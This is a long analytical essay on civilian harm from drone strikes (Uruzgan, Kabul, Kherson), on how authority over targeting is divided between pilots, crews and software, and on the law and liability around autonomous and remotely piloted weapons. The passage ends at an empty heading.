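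### Three vehicles in Uruzgan

On 21 February 2010, American special forces and Afghan troops were fighting insurgents in Uruzgan province, in southern Afghanistan, when three vehicles came down from the mountains a few miles away. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011), the Americans tracked the convoy for more than four hours, trying to decide whether it was hostile. A crew in Nevada flew a Predator drone and described what its camera showed. Analysts in Florida, called screeners, watched the same video and typed messages to the crew. The special forces commander on the ground decided whether to attack, and helicopters fired on the convoy.

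*Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the geographer Derek Gregory's reconstruction from the investigation file, published on Geographical Imaginations, describes how screeners reported seeing two children beside one of the vehicles at 5.38 in the morning. The pilot had already complained that the screeners were quick to report children but not rifles. A crew member read their message aloud and added that he hadn't seen two children. The pilot then told the soldiers' air controller that there were two "possible children". He later explained to the investigator that the crew used "possible" when they were unsure of something the screeners had reported.

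The commander on the ground was more patient. A few minutes earlier, a gunship overhead was about to leave for lack of fuel. That gave him a reason to attack at once, but he judged the convoy too far away and waited. Later that morning he approved the attack, and the helicopters fired missiles and rockets into the vehicles.

U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured. The vehicles carried more than 30 civilians. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, concluded that the Predator crew reported inaccurately and ignored or downplayed signs that the convoy was harmless. He also blamed the command posts, which should have analysed the evidence and passed it on. The ground commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going.

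General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded American and NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two others. He also asked the Air Force to investigate the drone crew. The Air Force later said it had disciplined the crew but did not specify the punishment.

### Eight hours in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, three days after a bombing at Kabul airport killed at least 182 people, an American drone fired a missile at a car in the city. Roque explains in *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* that a strike cell, a team based in Qatar, was responsible for stopping further attacks. The cell mistook Zamarai Ahmadi, an aid worker, for a possible attacker and followed him as he drove. The drone's crew flew it and released the missile, but the strike cell decided to attack.

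The missile killed three men and seven children. Neither Ahmadi nor anything in his car was dangerous. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in AFG* (2021) concluded that the people involved in the strike had believed they were attacking an imminent threat. They had relied mainly on intelligence and on eight hours of watching the car and the people in it.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found mistakes in carrying out the Kabul drone strike, breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that the video also showed signs of a child at the site two minutes before the launch, but the strike cell missed them. Said pointed out in Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible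 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* that he had weeks to study the video, while the cell had only hours.

Even so, eight hours is far longer than any FPV pilot gets, and a simple calculation shows why more watching may not help. Suppose one driver in 1,000 is carrying a bomb, and the drone's camera records ten actions, such as loading a container, that are each twice as likely for a bomber as for anyone else. If the ten clues are independent, the odds that the driver is a bomber become

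2¹⁰ × 1/999 ≈ 1

or about an even chance. But if the watchers find the last nine actions suspicious only because of the first, the ten together are worth no more than one clue, and the odds are about 2 in 1,000. The watchers may feel equally sure in both cases.

Said found no violation of the law. According to The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike*, he did not recommend discipline and left the matter to commanders. They recommended no punishment, and in December 2021 the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, agreed. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* criticises how narrow the findings were. Said had repeatedly warned against drawing wider conclusions from what he called a "very unique" strike, but a team had already talked itself into a mistake in Uruzgan.

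### Pilots who hunted civilians in Kherson

In the Russian attacks in Kherson, a province in southern Ukraine, the pilots could see that their victims were civilians. *They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, examined attacks since July 2024 along more than 100 kilometres of the Dnipro River. The commission, which the UN Human Rights Council set up, interviewed 91 people and studied more than 300 videos, matching 124 of them to exact locations.

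Most of the drones were ordinary commercial models that Russian units had adapted to drop explosives. The pilot had almost full control, following people through a live camera, picking a target and releasing the weapon. Most attacks took place in daylight. In January 2025, a 33-year-old man in Kherson city saw a drone following him and hid under a tree. The drone stopped above him and dropped an explosive that badly injured his leg. Some pilots waited to attack until a car had stopped and its passengers had opened the doors.

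These pilots had the clear picture and time to think that defenders of pilot control want a pilot to have, and they used them to kill more effectively.

Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured by drones in two districts of the province between June 2024 and 10 March 2025. The commission concluded that Russian forces had deliberately attacked civilians to spread terror, and that the killings were crimes against humanity carried out under a coordinated state policy. Russian Telegram channels posted the drones' footage, sometimes with music. The commission found no sign that the Russian authorities had tried to stop the attacks.

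The commission extended its findings in *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity targeting civilian population through drone attacks* (2025). The affected area stretched over 300 kilometres, and the commission had identified drone units and their commanders, all in one group of forces under a centralised command. It also examined Russian allegations that Ukrainian drones had attacked civilians in occupied areas, but could not reach a conclusion because it had no access to the territory, feared for witnesses' safety and got no answers from Russia.

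In September 2026 the commission's chairman, Erik Møse, said that casualties from drones near the front had risen and that videos indicating deliberate attacks were still appearing (Pitsuriak and Kovalenko, 2026, *The number of civilian casualties from long-range Russian attacks has increased*). UN monitors attributed 68 deaths and 380 injuries across Ukraine to short-range drones in October, but these figures don't separate deliberate attacks from mistakes. *Кървав октомври 2026 г* (2026), a Bulgarian report, gives the October figures and adds that casualties in Kherson fell that month, perhaps partly because of a local ceasefire.

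Punishment has been rare. IWPR's *Ukraine* describes the first conviction of a Russian drone pilot in the Kherson region. In May 2023, Corporal Stepan Suminin dropped a grenade near a married couple in civilian clothes, seriously wounding the husband. He told his brother that it made no difference whether the wounded were soldiers or civilians, and that "any male person is a target". A court convicted him in June 2025, partly on the evidence of his messages and a photograph of the drone, and sentenced him in his absence to 12 years. The sentence will begin only if he is arrested. Prosecutors in the region had opened 3,339 cases about drone attacks, but pilots are hard to identify when they work five to 15 kilometres away.

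### What a different division of authority could have changed

People misread the scene in Uruzgan and Kabul, whereas pilots in Kherson meant to kill civilians. In Uruzgan, the crew and chain of command also expected an attack and discounted a warning.

| Failure | More authority for the pilot | Shared control | Machine veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading a scene | Helps only if the pilot sees better than everyone else | May free some attention | Could flag people the crew missed |
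| Pressure from the crew or commanders | Helps a pilot who has doubts, but not if the pilot is the one pressing | Little effect | Could block the weapon until someone answers a warning |
| Intent to kill civilians | Makes killing easier | Flies the drone for the killer | Works only if the pilot's own side cannot remove it |

Predators and the larger Reapers can circle on autopilot, which left the crews in Uruzgan and Kabul free to study the video, much as Cummings recommended. They still misjudged what they saw. Giving the pilot more authority over the commander might have saved people if the pilot had been the one with doubts, but in Uruzgan the pilot was arguing with the people who reported seeing children.

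A machine veto might have helped in Kabul, where software searching the video for small figures would have had two minutes to find the child. But a strike cell that expected a bomb to go off might have dismissed an alarm, as the Predator crew had dismissed the screeners. An alarm would be harder to ignore if it locked the weapon until somebody outside the team had looked at the video. In Uruzgan, the lock would not have needed software that recognises children, because people had already recognised the children. The screeners could send messages but not stop the attack, and giving them the power to stop it would have been simpler than automating a veto.

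Adding people to the decision helps less if they influence one another. Suppose two people each wrongly approve one attack in ten. If they judge independently, both will wrongly approve 1 in 100. If the second person agrees with the first half the time and otherwise judges independently, both will wrongly approve 5.5 in 100. Someone who had not spent four hours hoping to support soldiers under threat would be a better check than another member of the same team.

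A veto is weakest against an army that wants to kill civilians. Arkin's ethical governor would require a second person to approve an override, but in Kherson that person might have been a commander who had ordered the attacks. The manufacturer's restrictions did not prevent the attacks. Many of the drones came from DJI, a Chinese company, and Russian units flew them even though DJI had stopped doing business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 and forbidden dealers to sell its products for combat.

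*Compliance Trap* (Holder, 2022) uses the Uruzgan attack to dispute the idea that civilians will be safe if armies break the law less often. The Kabul strike supports this, since Said found nothing unlawful in it even though it killed seven children. Rules against war crimes address what happened in Kherson, but preventing another strike like the one in Kabul depends more on how a team handles doubt.

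### Pilots who held fire

Other crews have used their control to spare people. Ruslan Anitin was the soldier who surrendered to a drone near Bakhmut. The crew's commander had decided to take him alive, and the Wall Street Journal later interviewed him in captivity. Ukraine's armed forces had already published instructions in late 2022 telling Russian soldiers how to surrender to a drone.

Soldiers surrendered to drones before drones were armed. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, signalled their surrender to an unarmed Pioneer drone that was finding targets for an American battleship. They had learned that shelling tended to follow when it flew over.

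Surrender to ground robots now seems possible too. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region without sending in infantry. Aerial drones and explosive ground robots first attacked the soldiers' position. When another robot approached, the soldiers held up a written sign, and a drone led them to Ukrainian lines. This account comes from the brigade, which had an interest in advertising its robots.

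Crews have also changed or broken off attacks to protect bystanders. In May 2017, a British Reaper crew watched Islamic State fighters prepare to execute prisoners before a crowd in Abu Kamal, Syria. According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew could not hit the executioners without endangering the crowd, so they fired at a guard on a nearby roof, and the people below scattered. American and British crews can also "shift cold", which means steering a laser-guided missile into empty ground after launch, but only while somebody still controls the missile.

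In Uruzgan, the helicopter crews stopped shooting when they noticed brightly coloured clothing and suspected that women were present. These crews were at the scene rather than watching from Nevada, and they had already killed people by the time they stopped.

Drone crews also sometimes recognise civilians in distress. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian soldier who shot at civilians sentenced to 15 years in absentia* (2023) shows a Ukrainian woman signalling to a drone after Russian soldiers shot at her car near Izium and injured her husband. The crew used a note to tell her to follow the drone to safety. Her husband also survived.

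A humanoid that copies its pilot's movements might make surrender easier. A flying drone needs a note or an agreed signal, but a humanoid's pilot could have it lower its rifle and beckon. The surrendering soldier would still have to trust the gesture, and the pilot would need to be sure the robot copied it correctly.

### Why restraint is hard to count

Decisions not to fire are harder to verify than strikes, which leave bodies, damage and witnesses. An attack that never happened usually leaves no evidence, and the person on the ground may not know that anyone was watching. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) used its standard method to verify casualties for *Deadly Drones* (2025), but no comparable organisation checks how often crews decide not to fire.

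Suppose drone crews face 100 decisions about civilians, wrongly attack in ten and hold fire in 90. If investigators learn of eight of the attacks but only three of the decisions to hold fire, wrongful attacks make up 73 per cent of the known cases but only 10 per cent of all decisions. The known cases therefore cannot show how often crews hold fire.

Not all of the missing information favours pilots, though. Armies have reason to publicise a captured soldier and keep quiet about a dead civilian. Ukraine's films of Russian soldiers surrendering also encourage others to give up, so the published cases are not a random sample. According to a New York Times analysis of a 66-page military report on the Kabul strike, relayed by Common Dreams, officials knew the missile had probably killed civilians, including children, but misled the public. Without reporters and relatives who could contradict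 the official account, the deaths might have been recorded as a successful attack on a bomber.

For a better count, armies would have to keep the video of every attack that crews considered, including those they abandoned, and let outsiders examine a random sample. Armies are unlikely to do that during a war because their methods and targets are secret, but they could at least record the abandoned attacks for their own training.

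### Who feels responsible

Defenders of pilot control often assume that people will be more careful if they feel responsible for what the machine does. Experiments suggest that a machine's involvement can weaken that feeling, even when the person still makes the decision.

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Caspar and colleagues, 2025), military cadets played drone operators deciding whether to attack, weighing the presence of enemies against the risk of harming others. In some rounds they decided alone, and in others an aggressive or a cautious AI advised them. The advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI.

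However, the cadets' sense of agency increased in the morally difficult cases when it was measured indirectly. Feeling that one caused something is evidently different from accepting responsibility for it. A pilot whose robot copies every movement could feel strongly that they caused the shot and still think the software's advice was partly to blame.

Human orders can have a similar effect. In 2016, Emilie Caspar and colleagues let people give one another small electric shocks for money. By an indirect measure, participants felt less sense of agency when an experimenter ordered the shocks than when they chose freely. Removing the software from a weapon would therefore still leave orders as a source of detachment, especially in a team like the one in Uruzgan, where one group described the convoy, another ordered the attack and a third fired.

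Handing over the whole task may be worse than taking advice. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In some, participants could earn more by misreporting the roll of a die. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the roll themselves, but only 12 to 16 per cent were honest when they could give an AI a general goal, such as making more money, and let it report for them. A vague instruction let them benefit from cheating without telling the machine to cheat. This supports requiring a pilot to select a particular person or vehicle, rather than letting the pilot order a robot to clear a building.

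People may involve a machine because it makes them feel less responsible. In the experiment reported in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided money with someone else and could use an AI. Those who used it gave away significantly less, and people who considered the AI more responsible were more likely to use it. This suggests why some pilots might welcome software that selects a target for them, although an experiment about money doesn't show how soldiers would behave.

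Onlookers may blame pilots more than pilots blame themselves. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people to judge harmful events involving a human and an AI, and participants tended to blame the human more. Pilots who felt that the machine shared the responsibility could be surprised by how much of the blame still fell on them.

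### What killing by video does to crews

Drone pilots are safe from the people they attack, but many still find killing distressing. Moral injury is the distress people feel after doing, or failing to prevent, something that violates their own moral beliefs. Fear often causes post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but a pilot can suffer moral injury without ever having been in danger.

*Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* reviews research on drone crews and identifies several reasons for their distress. Crews may watch a target for a long time, including when he is at home with his family, and then kill him. Afterwards, they often study the results in sharp video. The work also demands detachment, which can conflict with an ordinary aversion to killing.

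Studies have not found widespread PTSD among drone operators. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 American drone operators in 2014, and 4.3 per cent reported symptoms severe enough to suggest PTSD. In 2013, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjusting for differences such as age and previous deployments, they found no significant difference in the rate of mental health problems. These figures may be underestimates, because aircrew can lose permission to fly if they report such problems, and a PTSD questionnaire may miss guilt.

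A pilot's distress is also weak evidence of restraint. A pilot may fire without hesitation and regret it for years, or hold fire and feel guilty because the target later killed a friend. Someone like Suminin, who told his brother that any man was a target, may feel no distress. Armies should care for crews who suffer, but that suffering does not protect civilians.

### Moving the body instead of a stick

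A machine that copies the pilot's movements might make killing feel more personal. If so, pilots might hesitate more, suffer more afterwards, or both. Salatino's study of cadets did not compare body control with a control stick, and the surveys covered crews who flew with conventional controls, so the closest evidence comes from other settings.

In 2009, Joshua Greene and colleagues asked people whether they approved of killing one man to save five others from a runaway trolley. About 31 per cent approved of pushing him off a footbridge by hand, but 63 per cent approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a distant switch. In 2012, Fiery Cushman and colleagues had volunteers perform pretend acts of violence, such as hitting a false leg with a hammer. The volunteers knew that nobody would be hurt, but their blood vessels still tightened more, a sign of stress, when they performed the acts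 than when they watched someone else do so. Both results suggest that people dislike using their own bodies to cause harm.

Other findings point the opposite way. Kathryn Francis and colleagues reported in 2017 that people were more willing to push someone to his death in a virtual-reality version of the footbridge problem, using equipment that let them feel the push, than to approve of pushing him in a questionnaire. The experiment did not compare control by body movement with control by joystick. Patrick Markey and Kelly Scherer made a more direct comparison in 2009 with a violent video game, and found that motion-sensing controls did not increase the game's effect on players' hostility or aggressive thoughts. The players knew that their victims were imaginary, and the study did not test whether they would hold fire.

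Controlling a machine that copies the pilot's movements also differs from pushing someone off a footbridge because the pilot never touches the victim. If the pilot fires by pressing a separate switch, the last movement before the shot is the same as on a drone flown with a joystick. The switch prevents accidental shots, but it could therefore weaken any reluctance to kill that comes from using one's own body. It is probably still worth having, since accidental shots are a known danger and the extra reluctance is only a possibility.

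## What the law requires and who answers for harm

The law of war imposes the same duties on everyone who plans or carries out an attack, regardless of how a pilot feels about killing. The main written source is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. China, Russia and Ukraine have joined it. The United States has not, but it accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds even states that never joined the treaty.

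Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters and may aim only at fighters and military objects. They must not attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must take feasible precautions, such as checking what the target is and choosing a weapon that puts fewer civilians at risk. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the civilian harm would be excessive. They must not attack someone who clearly shows an intention to surrender.

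A precaution is feasible if it is practically possible in the circumstances, so a pilot's duties depend partly on the machine. A pilot who has a clear picture, a working link and ten seconds to spare must use them. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty to cancel applies only to people who have the authority and the practical possibility to do so. On that reading, a pilot whose drone has lost its link has no duty to call it back. The person who chose the weapon may still have broken the law. If a commander attacked a truck in a busy street with a radio-controlled drone when a fibre-optic one was available, a lawyer could argue that the commander failed to take a feasible precaution.

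### When a mirrored machine becomes an autonomous weapon

These duties fall on people, and diplomats have spent more than ten years arguing about weapons that automate some of the decisions. A machine's shape does not determine whether it is autonomous. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, explains that an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without human intervention, while a remotely operated drone may leave both to a person. A humanoid that only copies its pilot's arm movements is therefore not an autonomous weapon.

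The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the description covers weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without the operator's intervention. It excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out the attack decide both the specific target and the timing.

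The group's Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record how the experts understand these words, according to a machine-made transcript published by the United Nations. A weapon is judged by what it can do, whatever its designers built it for. The exclusion still applies if people choose a group of targets, such as a particular formation they have identified. But if they name only a category, such as tanks, and the machine works out which tanks to attack, the weapon is autonomous.

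The table applies this description to machines of the kinds discussed earlier.

| Machine | Who selects the target | Who decides when to fire | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid that copies its pilot's aim | Pilot | Pilot | No |
| Humanoid whose software pulls the aim towards the nearest person | Pilot and software | Pilot | Probably not, if it cannot fire without the pilot |
| Drone that finishes an attack on a marked truck | Pilot | Pilot, by starting the attack | Probably not, unless the software can switch to another vehicle |
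| Robot that waits for a good moment to shoot a person a human has verified | Human | Software | Probably |
| Robot with orders to shoot any armed person in a building | Software | Software | Yes |

American policy would probably classify the robot that waits differently. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Pentagon's three levels: semi-autonomous weapons, which roughly correspond to a human in the loop; operator-supervised weapons, which are closest to a human on the loop; and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows software to time the shot, provided an operator selected the target. A robot that shot a man an hour after he was verified as a target could therefore count as semi-autonomous under Pentagon policy, even if it would be considered autonomous in Geneva.

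Both definitions depend on the word "select". In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari calls the ability to select a target without human intervention the core of the Geneva definition. Neither definition deals well with software that shifts a pilot's aim from one person to another. The software changes who will die, but a person still pulls the trigger, so the rules for autonomous weapons probably don't apply.

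Many humanoids will also have more than one mode. A robot might copy its pilot in the morning and guard a gate by itself in the afternoon, with software that lets it fire. Under the chairman's reading, it has the capability all day. The exclusion would presumably cover the morning, when the pilot chooses each target and when to fire, but an army would need records of which mode the robot was in.

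### Rules on human control

The main American rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (*DoDD 3000.09*, 2023), requires designs that let the people who command and operate the weapons exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A department summary adds that those who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, and that the weapons must have performed well in realistic conditions.

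The word "appropriate" leaves much undefined. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States said that no fixed level of judgement would suit every situation, and that judgement over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for not clearing up the ambiguities of the 2012 version. An official quoted by Breaking Defense when the revision came out said that it did not prohibit any particular weapon.

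The directive doesn't apply to munitions that an operator guides manually, and it gives wire-guided munitions as an example. A fibre-optic FPV drone that a pilot flies by hand into a target therefore seems to be exempt. If the drone could lock onto the target, it would probably count as semi-autonomous. A humanoid with a rifle is not a munition, so it would probably come under the directive as soon as software helped aim the rifle.

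In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would write the 2023 directive's phrase into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the bill would also require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The Pentagon can rewrite a directive by itself, so a law would be harder to change, but it would not make "appropriate" any clearer.

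Baptista also reports that China's defence ministry called for human control in March 2026. A 2022 Chinese paper for the Geneva talks was more specific about what China would ban. It described an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, works without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five traits, and a humanoid that chose its own victims but had an off switch would not meet the description.

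The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants much stricter limits. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) repeated the 2021 call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The organisation finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering fighters. It would allow autonomous attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A civilian bus carrying soldiers is a military target only while it carries them, so a machine might strike it after it had returned to civilian use.

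Under the Red Cross proposal, an army could still use a humanoid with a rifle if a pilot chose every person it shot, but not if the humanoid chose its targets itself.

The experts' agreed text is looser and calls for "control and human judgment". Earlier wording put judgement first. In another United Nations transcript, Greece said it preferred the original but could accept the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. The United States had objected to the concept of human control itself. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records its argument that the term was new, that states understood it in different ways, and that the law of war did not require human control.

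According to 日本時事新聞, the text links human control to practical measures: states should use the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, place suitable limits on the scale, targets, duration and area of an operation, and make it possible to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against automation bias.

Turkey accepted the text only on the understanding that it does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, and that a machine may perform autonomous functions within a mission a person has authorised. Most drones that finish an attack by themselves would be permitted under that reading. The Geneva text offers little support for requiring full control, because it allows software to do a great deal as long as people set the limits.

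### Two more years of talks

The states that belong to the weapons convention met in Geneva in November 2026 and endorsed the experts' text. They gave the experts two more years to turn it into an instrument, an international document that may or may not bind states. The experts will recommend in 2028 whether it should become a binding protocol.

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
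|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Decision | A document of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. According to Anews, she stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity.

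Support for negotiations is wide, but the convention works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. In a UN General Assembly committee in October 2026, 163 states voted in favor of negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained. Fewer states have committed themselves to a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 halfway through the November conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

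Supporters of a treaty argue that general principles leave too much to national interpretation. At a preparatory meeting in September, Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Some states also think new rules are needed because the law of war binds states and individuals, not machines, a concern In den Bosch described to reporters in March, according to ThePrint. Supporters can point to the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon before armies used it.

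Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that these weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The United States argued in November that states could apply a non-binding document at once, without waiting for ratification, and revise it as technology changes. Like Russia, it said that autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians.

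A treaty also binds only the states that join. If the United States, Russia and China stayed out, it would restrict armies that are unlikely to build many of these machines. It might still discourage sales and make these weapons less respectable. That is less than campaigners hope for, but a non-binding text that every producer accepted and interpreted as it liked might achieve no more.

Rules for autonomous weapons could also encourage a bad design. If they exempt weapons when a person chooses what to attack and when, an army has a reason to put somebody in the motion-tracking suit even when the software does most of the aiming. The pilot would also be the obvious person to blame when the machine killed someone by mistake.

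### One shot under four arrangements

Suppose the pilot of a humanoid sees a fighter with a rifle 50 metres away and a shopkeeper standing a metre to the fighter's left. The pilot raises an arm to aim at the fighter. Software moves the muzzle by about a centimetre, the rifle fires, and the bullet kills the shopkeeper. Why the software moved the muzzle, and what chance the pilot had to prevent the death, depend on how the designers divided authority between pilot and software.

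| Arrangement | Why the software moved the muzzle | What the pilot could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Full control by the pilot | To keep the robot from falling | Waited until the robot was steady |
| Shared control with override | It averaged its own aim with the pilot's | Overridden it, if the pilot had noticed in time |
| Machine finishes the attack | It lost the marked fighter behind a car and followed the shopkeeper | Nothing, if the link had failed |
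| Machine may refuse | It moved the arm away from a door frame, and its legal check gave no warning | Looked at the sight again before firing |

The pilot pressed a separate trigger in the first, second and last arrangements. In the arrangement where the machine finished the attack, the pilot only marked the fighter and approved the shot.

### The pilot

A wrongful death is not automatically a crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so a pilot who meant to hit the fighter has not committed the war crime of attacking a civilian. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a slightly lower standard in the 2003 trial of Stanislav Galić, a general whose troops shelled and sniped at Sarajevo. It held that recklessness could be enough for this crime, but negligence could not. National and military law can punish lesser faults.

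| What the pilot knew | State of mind | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing suggested that the software would shift the aim | No fault | An accident |
| Training had covered the problem, but the pilot did not check the sight | Negligence | Military discipline, or a charge of negligent homicide in some countries |
| The aim had jumped twice that morning, and the pilot fired anyway | Recklessness | A manslaughter charge, or a war-crimes charge before some courts |
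| The sight was clearly on the shopkeeper when the pilot fired | Intent | A war-crimes charge |

Even serious negligence often ends in discipline rather than a trial. After the Kunduz hospital attack, the American military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime. It concluded that the attack was not a war crime because the crew had not known they were firing on a hospital.

A pilot with full control is the easiest to judge, because that pilot aimed, fired and could have waited for the robot to stop swaying. With shared control, a prosecutor would have to show that the pilot should have noticed the machine's correction. By the earlier calculation, even an ideal observer looking for a correction of this size would do little better than guess after one movement. The pilot who lost the link is responsible for marking the fighter and approving the shot, but could not have prevented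 the later switch to the shopkeeper. A pilot whose machine can refuse might say that the lack of a warning was reassuring, but that would be a weak excuse if the army had taught its pilots that the legal check misses four in ten protected people.

### The commander

A commander who orders an unlawful attack is responsible for the order. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can also be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit. The International Criminal Court's statute makes military commanders liable if they knew, or should have known, that their forces were committing crimes or about to commit them, and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish those crimes. "Should have known" is close to negligence, so the commander can be guilty with less knowledge than the pilot would need.

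But command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. If the pilot honestly aimed at the fighter, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented, and a robot cannot commit one because it has no intent. The doctrine therefore works best when pilots deliberately kill civilians, as in Kherson, and badly when a death is unintended, like the shopkeeper's.

Commanders still have their own duties. Suppose test reports showed that the software moves the aim to another person once in every 200 shots when people stand within two metres of each other. A commander who reads this and sends the robot into a crowded market has accepted a known danger to civilians. Depending on what the attack might achieve, that decision could be a failure to take precautions or make the attack disproportionate, whatever the pilot did.

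The commander's decisions differ with each arrangement. Under full control, they mainly concern training and where to use the robot. Under shared control, the commander may also approve how much of the aim the software supplies. If the machine can finish an attack, someone has to set how long and how far it may continue alone. If it can refuse, someone has to keep the no-strike list up to date and decide who may override a refusal. Written procedures for these choices would make it easier for a court to judge a commander, but armies are still writing them. An article in The Cove, an Australian Army forum, offers units five draft procedures for targeting with AI because official doctrine does not yet provide them.

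### The maker

An engineer who sets out to make a robot shoot civilians could be guilty as an accomplice. The International Criminal Court's statute generally requires an accomplice to act for the purpose of helping the crime, while other tribunals have found it enough that the accomplice knew the help would contribute to it. Neither standard covers an engineer who mistakenly gave the aim correction too much influence.

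Civil claims are easier to fit to the facts. In many countries a maker has to pay for harm from a defective product, sometimes without proof of negligence. The shopkeeper's family could argue that the design was defective, that this robot differed from the design, or that the maker had not warned the army. A balance controller that moved the muzzle without disabling the trigger could well count as a design defect, since the trigger is separate and disabling it would be a simple safeguard to add.

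American law, however, gives military suppliers strong protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine who drowned in a crashed helicopter sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards and water pressure held it shut. The Supreme Court ruled that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that only the supplier knew about. If the army had approved how the robot corrects its aim, the robot's maker could use the same defence. The defence would fail if the maker had hidden from the army test results showing that the correction selected bystanders as targets.

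Victims of combat may also be unable to sue a weapon's makers in American courts. After USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, relatives of the dead sued the United States and the companies that had made the ship's weapon system. An American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, holding that the exclusion of claims arising from wartime combat also protected the makers. The shopkeeper's family would probably fail in an American court for the same reason, even if they could prove a defect.

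### The state

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when soldiers exceed their orders. Additional Protocol I requires a state that breaks the law of war to pay compensation where the case demands it. Nobody has to prove that a particular official meant harm, and the state can't avoid responsibility by blaming the pilot or the software, because it chose to use both.

Legal responsibility for harm still requires a breach. The duty to take precautions extends only to what is feasible, so a death can be lawful if the army tested the robot properly, trained its pilot and had no reason to expect the software to fail. States party to the protocol must also review whether a new weapon would be lawful before using it. A useful review of a mirrored machine would have to cover the suit, the radio link, the software and the pilot together, because a rifle that is accurate when a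 soldier fires it could be indiscriminate when fired by a robot whose aim wanders by two metres.

Even when a military has clearly broken the law, a victim's family may receive little compensation. Individuals usually have no international court in which they can sue a foreign army, and foreign states are generally immune from suit in national courts, so payment often depends on politics. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on an Iranian airliner that a US warship had shot down in 1988, but it did not admit legal liability.

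### Whether existing law leaves a gap

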